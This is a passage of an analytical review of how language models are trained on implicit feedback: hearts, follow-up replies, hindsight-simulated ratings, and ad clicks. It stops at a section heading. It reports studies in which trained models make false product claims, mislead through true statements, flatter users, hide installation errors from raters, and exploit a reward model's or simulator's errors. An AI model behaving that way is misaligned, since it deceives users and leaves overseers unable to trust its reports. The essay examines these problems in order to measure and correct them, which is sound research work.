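A reaction appears only if a user both likes the reply and reacts to it. Suppose 80% of people like the working fan fix, but only 1% of those react, because the rest are busy opening the laptop. Suppose also that 40% like a friendly goodbye, and 5% of those react with a heart. The fix then gets 8 hearts per 1,000 readers and the goodbye gets 20. A classifier that predicts hearts, as Meta's did, will correctly score the goodbye higher.

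Silence reveals little about either message. If p is the chance that someone likes an answer and t the chance that they would react if they did, then

P(liked it, given no reaction) = p(1 − t)/(1 − pt)

This is 79.8% for the fix and 38.8% for the goodbye, almost the same as before anyone could react. Treating silence as dislike would mislabel most people who were pleased with the fix.

The proposed method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate p and another to estimate t. For each answer without a reaction, it uses these estimates to assign probabilities to three possibilities: the user liked the answer but didn't react, disliked it but would have reacted to a better one, or neither liked it nor was inclined to react. Both networks then train on these probabilities, and the process repeats. The estimate of p becomes the reward.

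Wang and colleagues prove that this removes the bias if the estimated proportions are correct. That condition is hard to meet because the data contain only the product of p and t. A product of 0.008 could mean that 80% like the fix and 1% of those react, or that 1% like it and 80% of those react. The equations treat the two networks symmetrically, so swapping their estimates would fit the reactions equally well. The developer needs other information to tell which estimate is which, such as answers from a sample of users asked directly.

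The published tests are encouraging but easier than real use. The researchers took three public datasets of answers already scored by raters, hid most of the positive scores to simulate silence, and tried to recover the hidden scores. On HelpSteer's helpfulness ratings, ImplicitRM explained 31% of the variation, compared with 12% when they treated silence as dislike and 28% with the best existing method. On a dataset of safety ratings, it explained 79%, compared with 55% and 75%. A policy trained with the safety reward model also did better on safety tests, as judged by another language model.

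In one set of tests, the share of liked answers that got a reaction ranged from 10% to 90%. At Meta, about one message in a thousand got a heart, so unless people dislike nearly everything the chatbot writes, the real share is far below 10%. The method also assumes that every reaction means approval. The paper mentions accidental clicks as an exception, but someone might also copy an answer to show a colleague how wrong it is.

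Even a perfect correction for missing reactions would only show what people thought of the answer. In the flight-booking experiment, the simulated users liked being told that they had a ticket. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, everyone rated the answers, and the ratings still favoured flattery.

### Learning from the next message

Users who don't press feedback buttons may still type a reply. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,000 replies from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A language model classified 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Replies therefore contain an opinion far more often than Meta's users left a heart, and most of these opinions are complaints.

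The researchers sorted users' replies into rejection, correction of an error, continued engagement with the answer, and explicit satisfaction. They removed unclear cases and used the remaining 186,000 examples to train reward models to predict the four grades as an ordered scale. Counting engagement as mildly positive is debatable, since people also ask related questions when an answer confuses them.

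Peng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model was better than several larger ones at recognising correct answers. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, it scored 69.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best of the older reward models. It scored 62.5% at predicting which answer people would choose, below the best model's 64.6%. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long, wrong answers. If so, complaints can reveal errors that a quick comparison misses. For the same amount of data, models also did better when the data came from more users.

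Complaints can be unreasonable, however, as when someone objects to a justified refusal. The researchers found and corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, 0.3% of the total. With the corrections, a smaller version of the reward model preferred a proper refusal to a harmful answer 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%. But it then favored refusals too often on ordinary requests, where its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a refusal fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

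Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with the reward model. Their method gives the language model the original prompt again, together with the user's next message, and recalculates the probability of each token in the answer it had already given. The learning signal for a token is

log P(token, given the prompt and the next message) − log P(token, given the prompt)

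Training makes tokens with a positive value more likely and tokens with a negative value less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes but adds that water is wet, and the user objects. With the objection in context, the model gives the extra words a lower probability. If the probability of one of them falls from 60% to 6%, its value is −2.3. The model then learns to leave such words out when given only the original request. When the user changes the subject instead, the values are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing.

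The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations selected because they contained feedback. Its AlpacaEval score rose from 49.3 to 51.9, and its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9 to 85.0. Training on randomly chosen conversations produced gains about half as large and slightly lowered results on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. In a separate test with simulated users, a smaller model learned one user's preferred style within 50 exchanges and unlearned it when the preference reversed.

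This flexibility is also a risk, because the method cannot independently check whether the user is right. Shapira and colleagues provoked sycophancy by having a user reply, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Reward models were slightly more likely to favour agreement after this kind of prompt than after a gentler suggestion. If such a reply makes a model less confident in a correct answer, Kleine Buening and colleagues' method trains it to give that answer less often. They acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish good feedback from bad and that users could steer a model towards misleading or unsafe behaviour.

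Follow-up messages can still give evidence of whether an answer worked, which a heart almost never does. A programmer may paste in the error message from suggested code, and the laptop's owner may write that the fan still rattles. Both have tried the answer, much as a developer decides to keep suggested code after some use. In such cases, learning from the next message is a better guide to usefulness than correcting for missing hearts.

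Users who reply to a chatbot's advice are not typical. Someone whose fan still rattles has more reason to return to the chat than someone whose fan has gone quiet. A person who lost a friend after following flattering advice may not learn that the advice was bad until months later, and would probably not go back to the old conversation to say so. To get that information, a developer would have to ask for it after the consequences were known.

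## Ratings given after the consequences are shown

A user who rates advice at the end of a conversation is partly predicting how well the advice will turn out. Someone who has asked a shop's chatbot which television to buy does not yet know what the television can do, so the rating depends on what they expect. Because the chatbot's answers shape that expectation, training on the rating can reward false claims about what the television can do.

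Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which raters see a simulated outcome of a model's advice before they judge it. A language model simulates what happens after the conversation, because waiting for real outcomes would be slow and deliberately exposing people to bad advice would be wrong.

### Foresight and hindsight value

Let s be the state of the world after the conversation, including what the television can really do, z the user's state of mind, and θ the user's preferences. EU(s, z; θ) is the total value the user can expect from that point on, with later benefits discounted. Then

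foresight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from the user's beliefs

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z; θ), with s drawn from a world model

A world model is any model that predicts outcomes. The user's state of mind appears in both formulas because it affects what they buy. In the hindsight value, however, the conversation can change what the user buys but can't change the product itself.

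Suppose a buyer needs 8K resolution, and none of the three televisions on offer has it. A suitable purchase at the lowest price counts as 1, an unsuitable one as −1, and no purchase as 0. If the chatbot says that none of the televisions fits, the buyer leaves, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it claims that the cheapest set has 8K and the buyer is 90% convinced, the hindsight value is −1, but the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a rating based on foresight rewards the false claim.

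### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues built a simulated marketplace with ten types of product. Each conversation involved three options, described by a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the table of features, with some entries marked unspecified, but the buyer could not and had to ask. If the buyer chose a suitable product, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

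In one example, the buyer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The table did not specify option B's resolution, so the utilities below are for the case where it was not 8K.

| Choice | Price | Resolution | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 |
| C | $1,438 | 8K | 1,438 / 1,438 = 1 |
| No purchase | – | – | 0 |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended B as the most affordable 8K television, and the buyer chose it. Another chatbot, trained on ratings given after the outcome, recommended C.

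A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the buyer and simulated the outcomes. It also rated the conversations in pairs, playing a customer who had visited two shops and choosing the one that had served the customer better. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons to train Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and 1,000 for validation. They trained the models either with a reward model, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), or directly on the pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

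The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Method | When the rater judged | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Before the outcome | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After the outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Before the outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After the outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. Since no purchase can score below −1, an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated buyers bought something unsuitable and would have done better to leave the shop without asking anything. With hindsight ratings, both satisfaction and utility rose. An average utility of 0.18 is still only a little better than never buying, although the highest possible average is below 1 because some shops had nothing suitable.

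The pattern was similar when Llama-3-8B recommended restaurants and online courses. Immediate ratings raised satisfaction and lowered utility, and hindsight substantially raised utility.

A rater who sees only part of an outcome can miss a failure. In one example, a buyer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only A did. The buyer paid $950, for a utility of 0.81. Someone who learns only that the racks adjust has no reason to complain. Judging usefulness requires comparing two results, and the raters with partial hindsight in these experiments saw limited information about what happened. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle hindsight", which gave raters the full set of information and aligned their satisfaction with utility.

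### The study with human participants

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in the United States, recruited through the research platform Prolific. One version was trained on immediate ratings and the other on partial hindsight, both with DPO. Ten people saw each version in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature or the price before deciding. The models had generated the answers in advance.

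Everyone rated the service after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, while people who had bought nothing received no new information. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
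| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two models' first ratings were almost identical, so an A/B test based on immediate reactions, like those OpenAI ran before its GPT-4o update, would not have distinguished them. For the model trained on immediate ratings, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with their utility.

The difference in utility is 0.59, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.80 if every participant is treated as independent. That interval does not include the uncertainty from using only ten scenarios. The study took about five minutes, and nobody spent their own money or lived with a television afterward. The study is good evidence that the hindsight-trained model gave real people more accurate product information, but weaker evidence about consequences that people have to experience before they can judge them.

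### Tests outside the shop

The researchers trained the models only on shopping, but the effects extended to other tests. On TruthfulQA, the hindsight-trained model was more accurate than the one trained on immediate ratings. HaluEval tests whether a model can detect made-up information in a given answer, and TrustLLM covers several aspects of trustworthiness.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | After immediate ratings | After hindsight |
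|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM, average accuracy on hallucination tests | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM, answers that shift with the user's preference (lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| TrustLLM, refusals to disclose private information | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The published tables omit margins of error, so some of these differences are too small to mean much. The fall on HaluEval is harder to dismiss, and training a chatbot to please shoppers seems to have made it worse at recognising false statements about unrelated subjects.

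### Indifference to truth

A model might make more false claims because training has damaged its knowledge, or because its claims no longer depend on that knowledge. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard for their truth. The study used the same models trained on immediate ratings as the shopping experiment, so it extends that experiment but does not independently replicate it.

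Each of the 1,200 shopping scenarios had three versions. The cheapest product had the feature the buyer wanted in one version and lacked it in another, and in the third the chatbot's table did not specify whether it had the feature. When the feature was absent, Llama-3-8B claimed it was present in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the feature was unspecified, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

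To estimate what the model "believed", they asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability p it gave to the statement being true. They compared this with y, which is 1 if the chatbot told the buyer the statement was true and 0 if it said it was false:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

The index is near 0 when a model's claims closely follow its beliefs and near 1 when they are unrelated to them. A consistent liar would also score near 0, because its claims would still depend on its beliefs. Training on immediate ratings raised the index by 0.285, but the model's multiple-choice answers remained better calibrated than its claims. This suggests that the reward mostly changed what the model reported, which may be why a different reward could correct it.

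Training also increased paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. Before training, paltering was associated with 0.49 lower utility, after controlling for three other kinds of misleading language. After training, the difference was 0.89, compared with 0.53 for unverified claims. Fact-checking each sentence would miss paltering, but a rater who sees that a purchase was unsuitable can penalise the response without finding the misleading sentence.

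These labels are uncertain, however. OpenAI's o3-mini assigned them and matched the majority of human judges 70–90% of the time, but the judges agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance.

### Raters who see part of what happened

A rater can also be wrong about the past. An AI agent may install software or search the web while the user sees only a summary. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this mathematically. If s is what happened, o(s) is what the rater sees, and G is the true value, the rater judges

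G_obs(s) = average of G over everything the rater thinks could have produced o(s)

Standard RLHF then trains the policy to maximise the average of G_obs, so the policy learns to produce events that look good to a rater with a limited view.

In one example, an agent can hide error messages while installing a program. Suppose installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 6, a failure −5, and not trying 0. If errors are visible, the average rating is 0.5. If the agent hides them, a failed installation leaves a silent log. A rater who thinks a silent log has a 10% chance of being a failure and a 90% chance of meaning the agent never tried rates it −0.5. Hiding errors then raises the average rating to 2.75, although just as many installations fail. The gain disappears only if the rater treats every silent log as a failure.

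A suspicious rater can create a different problem. When a successful installation normally produces no message, a rater who assumes that silence means the agent skipped the job may teach it to print long logs that the user would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation. They prove that if what the rater sees is a fixed function of what happened, a top-rated policy that is not truly optimal must show at least one of these faults, compared with an optimal policy that would not earn top ratings.

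Developers could try to correct for what raters cannot see. In four small simulations, giving the learning method an exact description of what the rater saw and believed led to the best policy in three cases. In the fourth, the feedback was not enough to identify what the rater valued. Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to specify than a simulated rater's.

Hindsight simulation shows the rater more, but the theory still applies to whatever the simulation omits. For example, the dishwasher buyer saw the racks but not the cheaper machine. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out cases where the AI itself reports the outcome, such as a system that manages someone's savings and tells them the balance is growing. A simulated outcome has to come from a source that the policy cannot influence in this way.

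### Whether the model can bend a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model need not be accurate, because its errors are independent of what the chatbot tells the buyer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting them. They tested this by using the chatbot's own underlying model to simulate outcomes. Llama-2-7B trained this way with PPO reached a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the 70-billion-parameter model did the simulation and −0.71 with immediate ratings.

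This works well for random errors. If the simulator reverses a fifth of the outcomes, unsuitable televisions will score −0.6 on average instead of −1, and leaving the shop will still score higher. Systematic errors are more dangerous. Suppose 20% of cheap televisions with unspecified resolution have 8K, but 70% have it in the simulator. Recommending one has a simulated value of 0.4 and a real value of −0.6. The chatbot cannot alter this error, but it can learn to steer buyers towards products the simulator overrates. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) calls such exploitation a key risk and recommends continually checking simulators against real records and human judgements.

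The independence argument also relies on the simulator being able to work out the result without reading the conversation. In shopping it can, because it needs only the buyer's choice of A, B, C or nothing. But to predict whether a laptop fan will fall silent, it needs the actions the advice recommended, and for advice about a quarrel, the exact words may matter. A simulator that reads the advice can be misled by confident writing, just as a human rater can. Another model could first reduce the advice to a plain list of actions, but that model would have to read the advice and could be misled too.

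Even when raters see the correct outcome, the conversation can still bias their ratings. A chatbot could persuade a buyer that 8K was never important, and the buyer might then be content with the wrong television. The definition of hindsight value avoids this by holding the user's preferences fixed, but a real conversation may change them.

### How well simulated people stand in for real ones

The method also needs the simulated buyer to act and judge as people would. Liang and colleagues checked this in ten scenarios with 30 participants each. Llama-3.1-70B chose the same shop as the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten matches out of ten is encouraging but statistically compatible with a true rate of about 70%. The test was also limited to buyers with simple, explicit requirements.

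Language models simulate people less realistically when those people hold mistaken beliefs. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models played students with particular misconceptions. When given feedback, they tended to drop the misconception and solve the problem again, and they reacted similarly whether or not the feedback addressed their mistake. More capable models were more prone to this. If a simulated user recovered from bad advice this easily, the advice would look harmless.

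Better user simulators may help. Liang and colleagues simulated users by instructing models to act as them, but *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that models trained to produce hidden ratings and thoughts before replying were more realistic than models that were only instructed. Liang and colleagues also trained chatbots with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether a much larger model would learn subtler ways to get high ratings from a rater who knows the outcome.

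### Long delays and work in 2026

Many consequences take far longer to appear than the resolution of a television. Liang and colleagues prove that when a rater sees N steps into the future, the part they miss can change a comparison between two outcomes by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount applied at each step, and r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards per step. The bound shrinks as N grows, but may do so slowly. If each step is a month and γ is 0.99, a rater who sees one year of outcomes could miss up to 88% of the largest possible difference. After ten years, the figure is 30%. Advice about a career or a pension therefore needs a long simulation. The theorem also assumes that the outcomes shown are correct.

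Researchers have started to build simulations of this length. In *E2Sim*, Gong, Yin and colleagues (2026) simulate people's work and daily lives, including delayed results that affect people's later actions. They describe training assistants on the simulation only as a potential application. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) used simulated user reactions to train a recommender system. Over ten rounds, the system earned more reward than the alternatives, but the simulator itself assigned that reward. About 48% of the simulator's errors came from choices that were inherently random or depended on context unavailable to it, and a larger simulator would not remove those errors.

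Training with simulated users is now common enough that *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, treats it as a separate approach, but most of this work rewards completing a task or sounding empathetic. Liang and colleagues published their method in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. No one seems to have independently replicated their results yet, or publicly reported training a commercial assistant with their method.

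*Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) tested a related idea in a small experiment where a model scored an agent's individual steps, either with hindsight (knowing how the task ended) or without it. The agent solved 77 of 128 tasks before training. After six training updates, it solved 70 with hindsight scoring and 72 without. Only 7 of the 96 groups of attempts in the hindsight run contained any difference in reward to learn from, so the result is weak evidence about whether hindsight would help over a longer run. The experiment also assigned credit only for an agent's actions and did not involve a user's expectations.

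## Advertising text rewarded by clicks

Millions of times a day, companies that sell advertising record what people do after reading a text, so they do not have to simulate it. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes how Meta used such records to train AdLlama, a language model that rewrites advertisers' text. Its reward came from the click-through rate, the share of an ad's views that lead to a click.

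The idea of rewarding ad text by clicks is older than Meta's AdLlama. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (Murakami, Hoshino and Zhang, 2023) traces it to Hughes and colleagues, who in 2019 used reinforcement learning to generate ads, with a reward from a model that predicted clicks. AdLlama stands out for its trial, which involved nearly 35,000 advertisers.

### From advertisers' tests to a reward

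Before AdLlama, Meta already offered advertisers a tool for testing several human-written versions of an ad's main text while keeping the image, title and targeting criteria the same. Jiang and colleagues took pairs of texts from these tests and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred. They kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times. They then trained a reward model on the resulting pairs, about 7 million in total, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

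They also tried training a reward model to predict the click-through rate of a single text, but it was worse at ranking similar texts. A likely reason is that much of a click-through rate depends on things other than the wording. Suppose a restaurant's two texts get 4.0% and 4.4%, while an estate agent's two get 1.0% and 1.1%. A model that predicts rates can remove most of its error by learning that food ads get more clicks than housing ads. In a preference pair, each text is compared only with another text for the same ad, so the model has to learn from the wording.

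These pairs are still imperfect experiments because the testing tool also looks for the text that attracts the most engagement. If it starts showing that text more often during the test, the two texts may reach different people even with the same targeting criteria.

Meta's reward model picked the winner in about 57% of new pairs, while InstructGPT's predicted its contractors' choices 72% of the time. Luck in the click counts may explain part of the gap. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.00% and 3.15%, and Facebook shows each one 2,000 times. They get 60 and 63 clicks on average, but the worse text will get more clicks in about 39% of such tests. A reward model that always picked the better text would therefore agree with only 61% of these labels. Labels are more reliable when texts have more views or their click-through rates differ more, so this calculation does not show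 how close Meta's reward model came to the best possible score.

In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with product titles on a large shopping platform. They trained models on pairs of titles and tested them on products with many views. Accuracy was 52.3% when the training products had at most 100 views, 54.9% with 101 to 500 views, and 57.6% with more than 500.

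Meta then trained AdLlama to make the following as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − α · length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's text, y is the rewritten version, and length is the number of tokens. The first two terms are the usual RLHF objective. Jiang and colleagues added the third because the model tended to write overly long texts. If α were 0.01, for example, 20 extra tokens would lower the reward by 0.2 points. The longer text would then be worth writing only if the reward model assigned it more than a 55% chance of beating the shorter one.

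Over-optimisation occurred here too. After a certain point, the texts became irrelevant or repetitive even though the reward model's score kept rising. The researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgements to choose among saved copies of AdLlama. A second reward model can reveal that the policy is exploiting a quirk of the first. But both models learned from clicks, so neither would penalise a misleading text that people tend to click on.

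### The trial on Facebook

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to either AdLlama or an earlier kind of model. Both models started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The earlier kind had learned only to imitate selected rewrites of ads, some by a larger language model and some by contractors. Advertisers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions.

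The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama (p = 0.0296, 95% confidence interval about 0.7% to 13%), up from about 3.1% to 3.3%, after adjustment for each advertiser's past results and other characteristics. Without the adjustment, the rate was 3.44% with AdLlama and 3.04% without it, a relative difference of 13%. Both comparisons are fair because Meta assigned the models at random. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

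Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations, an average of 19.9 compared with 16.8, although the number of ads hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues see this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. The extra variations also make the main result harder to interpret, because Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, and having more to choose from could raise the click-through rate even if the average text were no better. The trial measured the effect of offering advertisers AdLlama, which includes any benefit from the extra variations.

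The trial compared AdLlama with a model trained by imitation, so it shows that training on clicks improved on imitation. It doesn't show whether clicks are a better reward than paid raters' comparisons of ads, because it included no model trained by RLHF on such comparisons. The paper's authors are all current or former employees of Meta, which sells the advertising.

### Why Meta used clicks instead of purchases

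Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks usually stand in for conversions, such as purchases, which are the advertiser's real goal. They used clicks because conversions are too rare to measure reliably. A common rule of thumb shows how much this matters. To have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each text needs roughly this many views:

n = 16p(1 − p)/δ²

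Here p is the rate and δ is the difference to detect. If 2% of views lead to a click and an advertiser wants to detect a 5% relative change, δ is 0.001 and each text needs about 314,000 views. If 0.05% of views lead to a purchase, δ for the same relative change is 0.000025 and each text needs about 12.8 million views. At these rates, a text with 2,000 views, the minimum in Meta's data, would get about 40 clicks and one purchase.

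Purchases can come days after the click, which delays training further. Clicks provide far more data, and sooner, but they are useful only if texts that get more clicks also lead to more purchases.

### When an early measure can replace a later one

Statisticians call an early measure that stands in for a later one a surrogate. Athey and colleagues developed the surrogate index, which uses one or more early measures to predict a later outcome. One first estimates from past data

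h(s, x) = average later outcome for people with early result s and background x

One then runs a short experiment and compares the average h between the groups. Suppose 2.5% of people who clicked on past ads bought the product, and nobody bought it without clicking. If background makes no difference, h is 0.025 for someone who clicks and 0 for someone who doesn't.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions for this to work. Applied to ads, they are:

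- Among people with the same background, who sees which text must not depend on anything that affects clicks or purchases. Random assignment ensures this.
- Among people with the same background and the same early result, knowing which text they saw must not help predict whether they buy.
- The relationship between clicks and purchases must be the same in the past data as in the new experiment.

According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), the second condition can fail because the text affects purchases other than through clicks, or because something unmeasured affects both clicks and purchases. The invented figures below, for a million views of each text, show both failures.

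| Text | Clicks | Purchases predicted from clicks | Actual purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 20,000 | 500 | 500 |
| Description with a teasing question | 30,000 | 750 | 500 |
| Description with a false promise of free shipping | 30,000 | 750 | 450 |

The teasing question attracts 10,000 curious people who never intended to buy. In the past data, people who already wanted the product were more likely both to click and to buy, so the index wrongly counts any extra click as a sign of extra sales. The false promise also loses some buyers, who leave when they see the delivery charge. Clicks rise by half but purchases fall by a tenth, an example of the surrogate paradox, in which the early measure improves while the later outcome gets worse. By the same rule of thumb, detecting the rise in clicks would take about 3,100 views per text, and detecting the fall in purchases would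 take about 3.2 million.

The third condition is especially hard to meet once a model trains on the surrogate. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. Suppose past experiments show that changes which make people more active after 7 days also make them more active after 60. A team could then raise activity on day 7 by sending a notification every seven days, but activity on day 7 would no longer predict activity on day 60. Reinforcement learning can produce similar shortcuts without anyone planning them.

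Experts at the workshop nevertheless thought that short-term and long-term effects are rarely opposite. Netflix researchers examined this in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), and Sigerson and colleagues report that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of those tests. But systematic evidence is scarce, partly because platforms usually stop tests early when the results are very bad.

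The known exceptions often involve content quality, which a model also changes when it rewrites an ad. Facebook once stopped demoting clickbait and some other low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In another test, Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications. They spent less time on the site at first, but more after a year.

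Correlations in past data are also a weak basis for choosing a surrogate. Workshop participants expected them to be misleading because people with more free time both engage more and keep coming back. The same concern applies to Meta's choice of heart reactions, which was based on a correlation with retention.

Even early revenue can be a poor target if later revenue is what matters. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) studied how to choose whom to target in order to raise revenue over 18 months. One approach used a surrogate index, which was fitted to the later outcome. After the first month, its estimates could not be distinguished from the actual 18-month effect. Targeting people to raise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice.

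### Usefulness to the advertiser, the platform and the reader

Which ad is more useful depends on whose results one measures. If the advertiser in the table pays 20 cents per click, the plain description costs $4,000 and brings 500 sales, at $8 each, while the false promise costs $6,000 and brings 450, at about $13 each. With the false promise, the platform earns 50% more, but the advertiser pays more for fewer sales, and 30,000 readers open a page that does not offer what the ad promised. A reward based on clicks favours the false promise, whereas one based on purchases would favour the plain description. Even purchases would not show whether the buyers were glad they bought the product.

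The AdLlama trial focused on clicks, views, and the numbers of ads and variations. Jiang and colleagues describe the gain in clicks as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. That follows only if the extra clicks are worth about as much as the others. With 6.7% more clicks, sales would rise unless the share of clickers who buy fell by about 6.3% or more. A drop that small would be very hard to detect from purchases.

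Misleading claims are a known problem in ads generated by language models. Murakami and colleagues describe work from 2021 in which researchers penalised unsupported phrases to stop a model adding attractive claims such as "free shipping" and "official site". Without this penalty, a significantly larger share of texts contained unsupported claims.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training for sales makes models less truthful. Two models with 8 billion parameters wrote sales pitches for electronics, and simulated customers chose between them. One method trained the models on the winning pitches, and the other also trained them to predict the customers' comments. With the second method, Llama 3.1 beat the original model in 55.9% of comparisons. People also chose the trained version's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

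Misrepresentation in Llama's pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a thousand. El and Zou call this a 14% increase, which is correct but makes a small change sound large. Qwen3's rate rose more, from 0.91% to 1.43%, when it was trained only on winning pitches, although its sales hardly improved. The results suggest that training for sales can increase false claims, but they do not show that the false claims caused the extra sales. The customers chose before anyone received a product, so they could not punish a false claim later.

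### Training on live clicks and conversions

AdLlama learned from a fixed set of human-written texts. Chen and colleagues instead showed shoppers titles from their own model alongside the existing human-written ones, and trained the model on the resulting clicks. Their first attempt used 50,000 pairs and treated them all equally. In live tests, the model's titles beat the human-written ones only 42.1% of the time.

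They then gave a pair more weight if the winning title had a large lead and if it also won in a second group of shoppers with identical settings. They also had a model imitate different successful examples to make the titles more varied. Compared with human-written titles, the full method raised clicks by 1.11% and revenue per thousand views by 1.02%.

Live click data keep the reward model up to date but do not prevent false claims. *INTERACTOR* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Baidu, which runs a Chinese search engine, combined a click predictor with checks on what its ads claimed. Baidu updates the predictor daily with new clicks. Two language-model judges check whether an ad contains relevant knowledge and whether the advertiser's page supports its claims. If the ad fails, the model that wrote it tries again using the judges' explanations.

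In one example, the model wrote an ad for electric pianos that promised free shipping. A judge objected that the advertiser's information did not mention free shipping, and the model removed the claim. The final ad still promised limited-time discounts, which do not appear in the page text printed with the example.

The share of ads that passed the check for unsupported claims rose from 72.6% with Baidu's previous method to 87.2% with the new one, while the predicted click-through rate stayed almost the same. A different language model from the training judge graded the ads, but it used the same instructions, so the improvement may partly reflect that judge's particular standards. In a live test covering more than 140,000 advertisers, ad revenue rose by 0.74% (95% interval 0.13% to 1.40%).

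Baidu also found no significant change in the number of daily users or in searches per person. This is weak evidence that readers were no worse off, because Baidu randomised individual search pages rather than people. The same person could see ads from both systems, so the test could hardly detect whether one system made people return less often.

Another Baidu system uses a reward more closely tied to purchases. In *RELATE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the chance that a view leads to both a click and a conversion, then used this prediction as part of the reward. In live use, the conversion rate per view was 9.19% higher than with an older production model. A model trained only by imitation had already raised the rate by 5.25% over that older model, so RELATE's advantage over imitation was about 3.7%. The paper gives no margin of error for these figures.

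The researchers also added the rewards one at a time and compared the models after 150 training steps. In the table, semantic quality combines correctness, relevance and compliance with advertising rules.

| Rewards used | Predicted conversions per view | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| The same, plus conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| The same, plus variety | 0.320% | 0.621 |
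| The same, plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |
| Full system, with penalties on individual tokens | 0.203% | 0.939 |

Rewarding conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate but made the ads less accurate, relevant or compliant. In the full system, quality recovered, but about three-quarters of the predicted gain disappeared. Part of the lost gain may have come from misleading claims that would have sold products, and part from ads that scored well only because of errors in the predictor. The full system also had more goals to learn in the same number of steps, which may have reduced the gain. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because it used only predicted conversions. Even when the reward was closer to a sale, the ads still had to be checked for accuracy.

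## Code rewarded by automated tests

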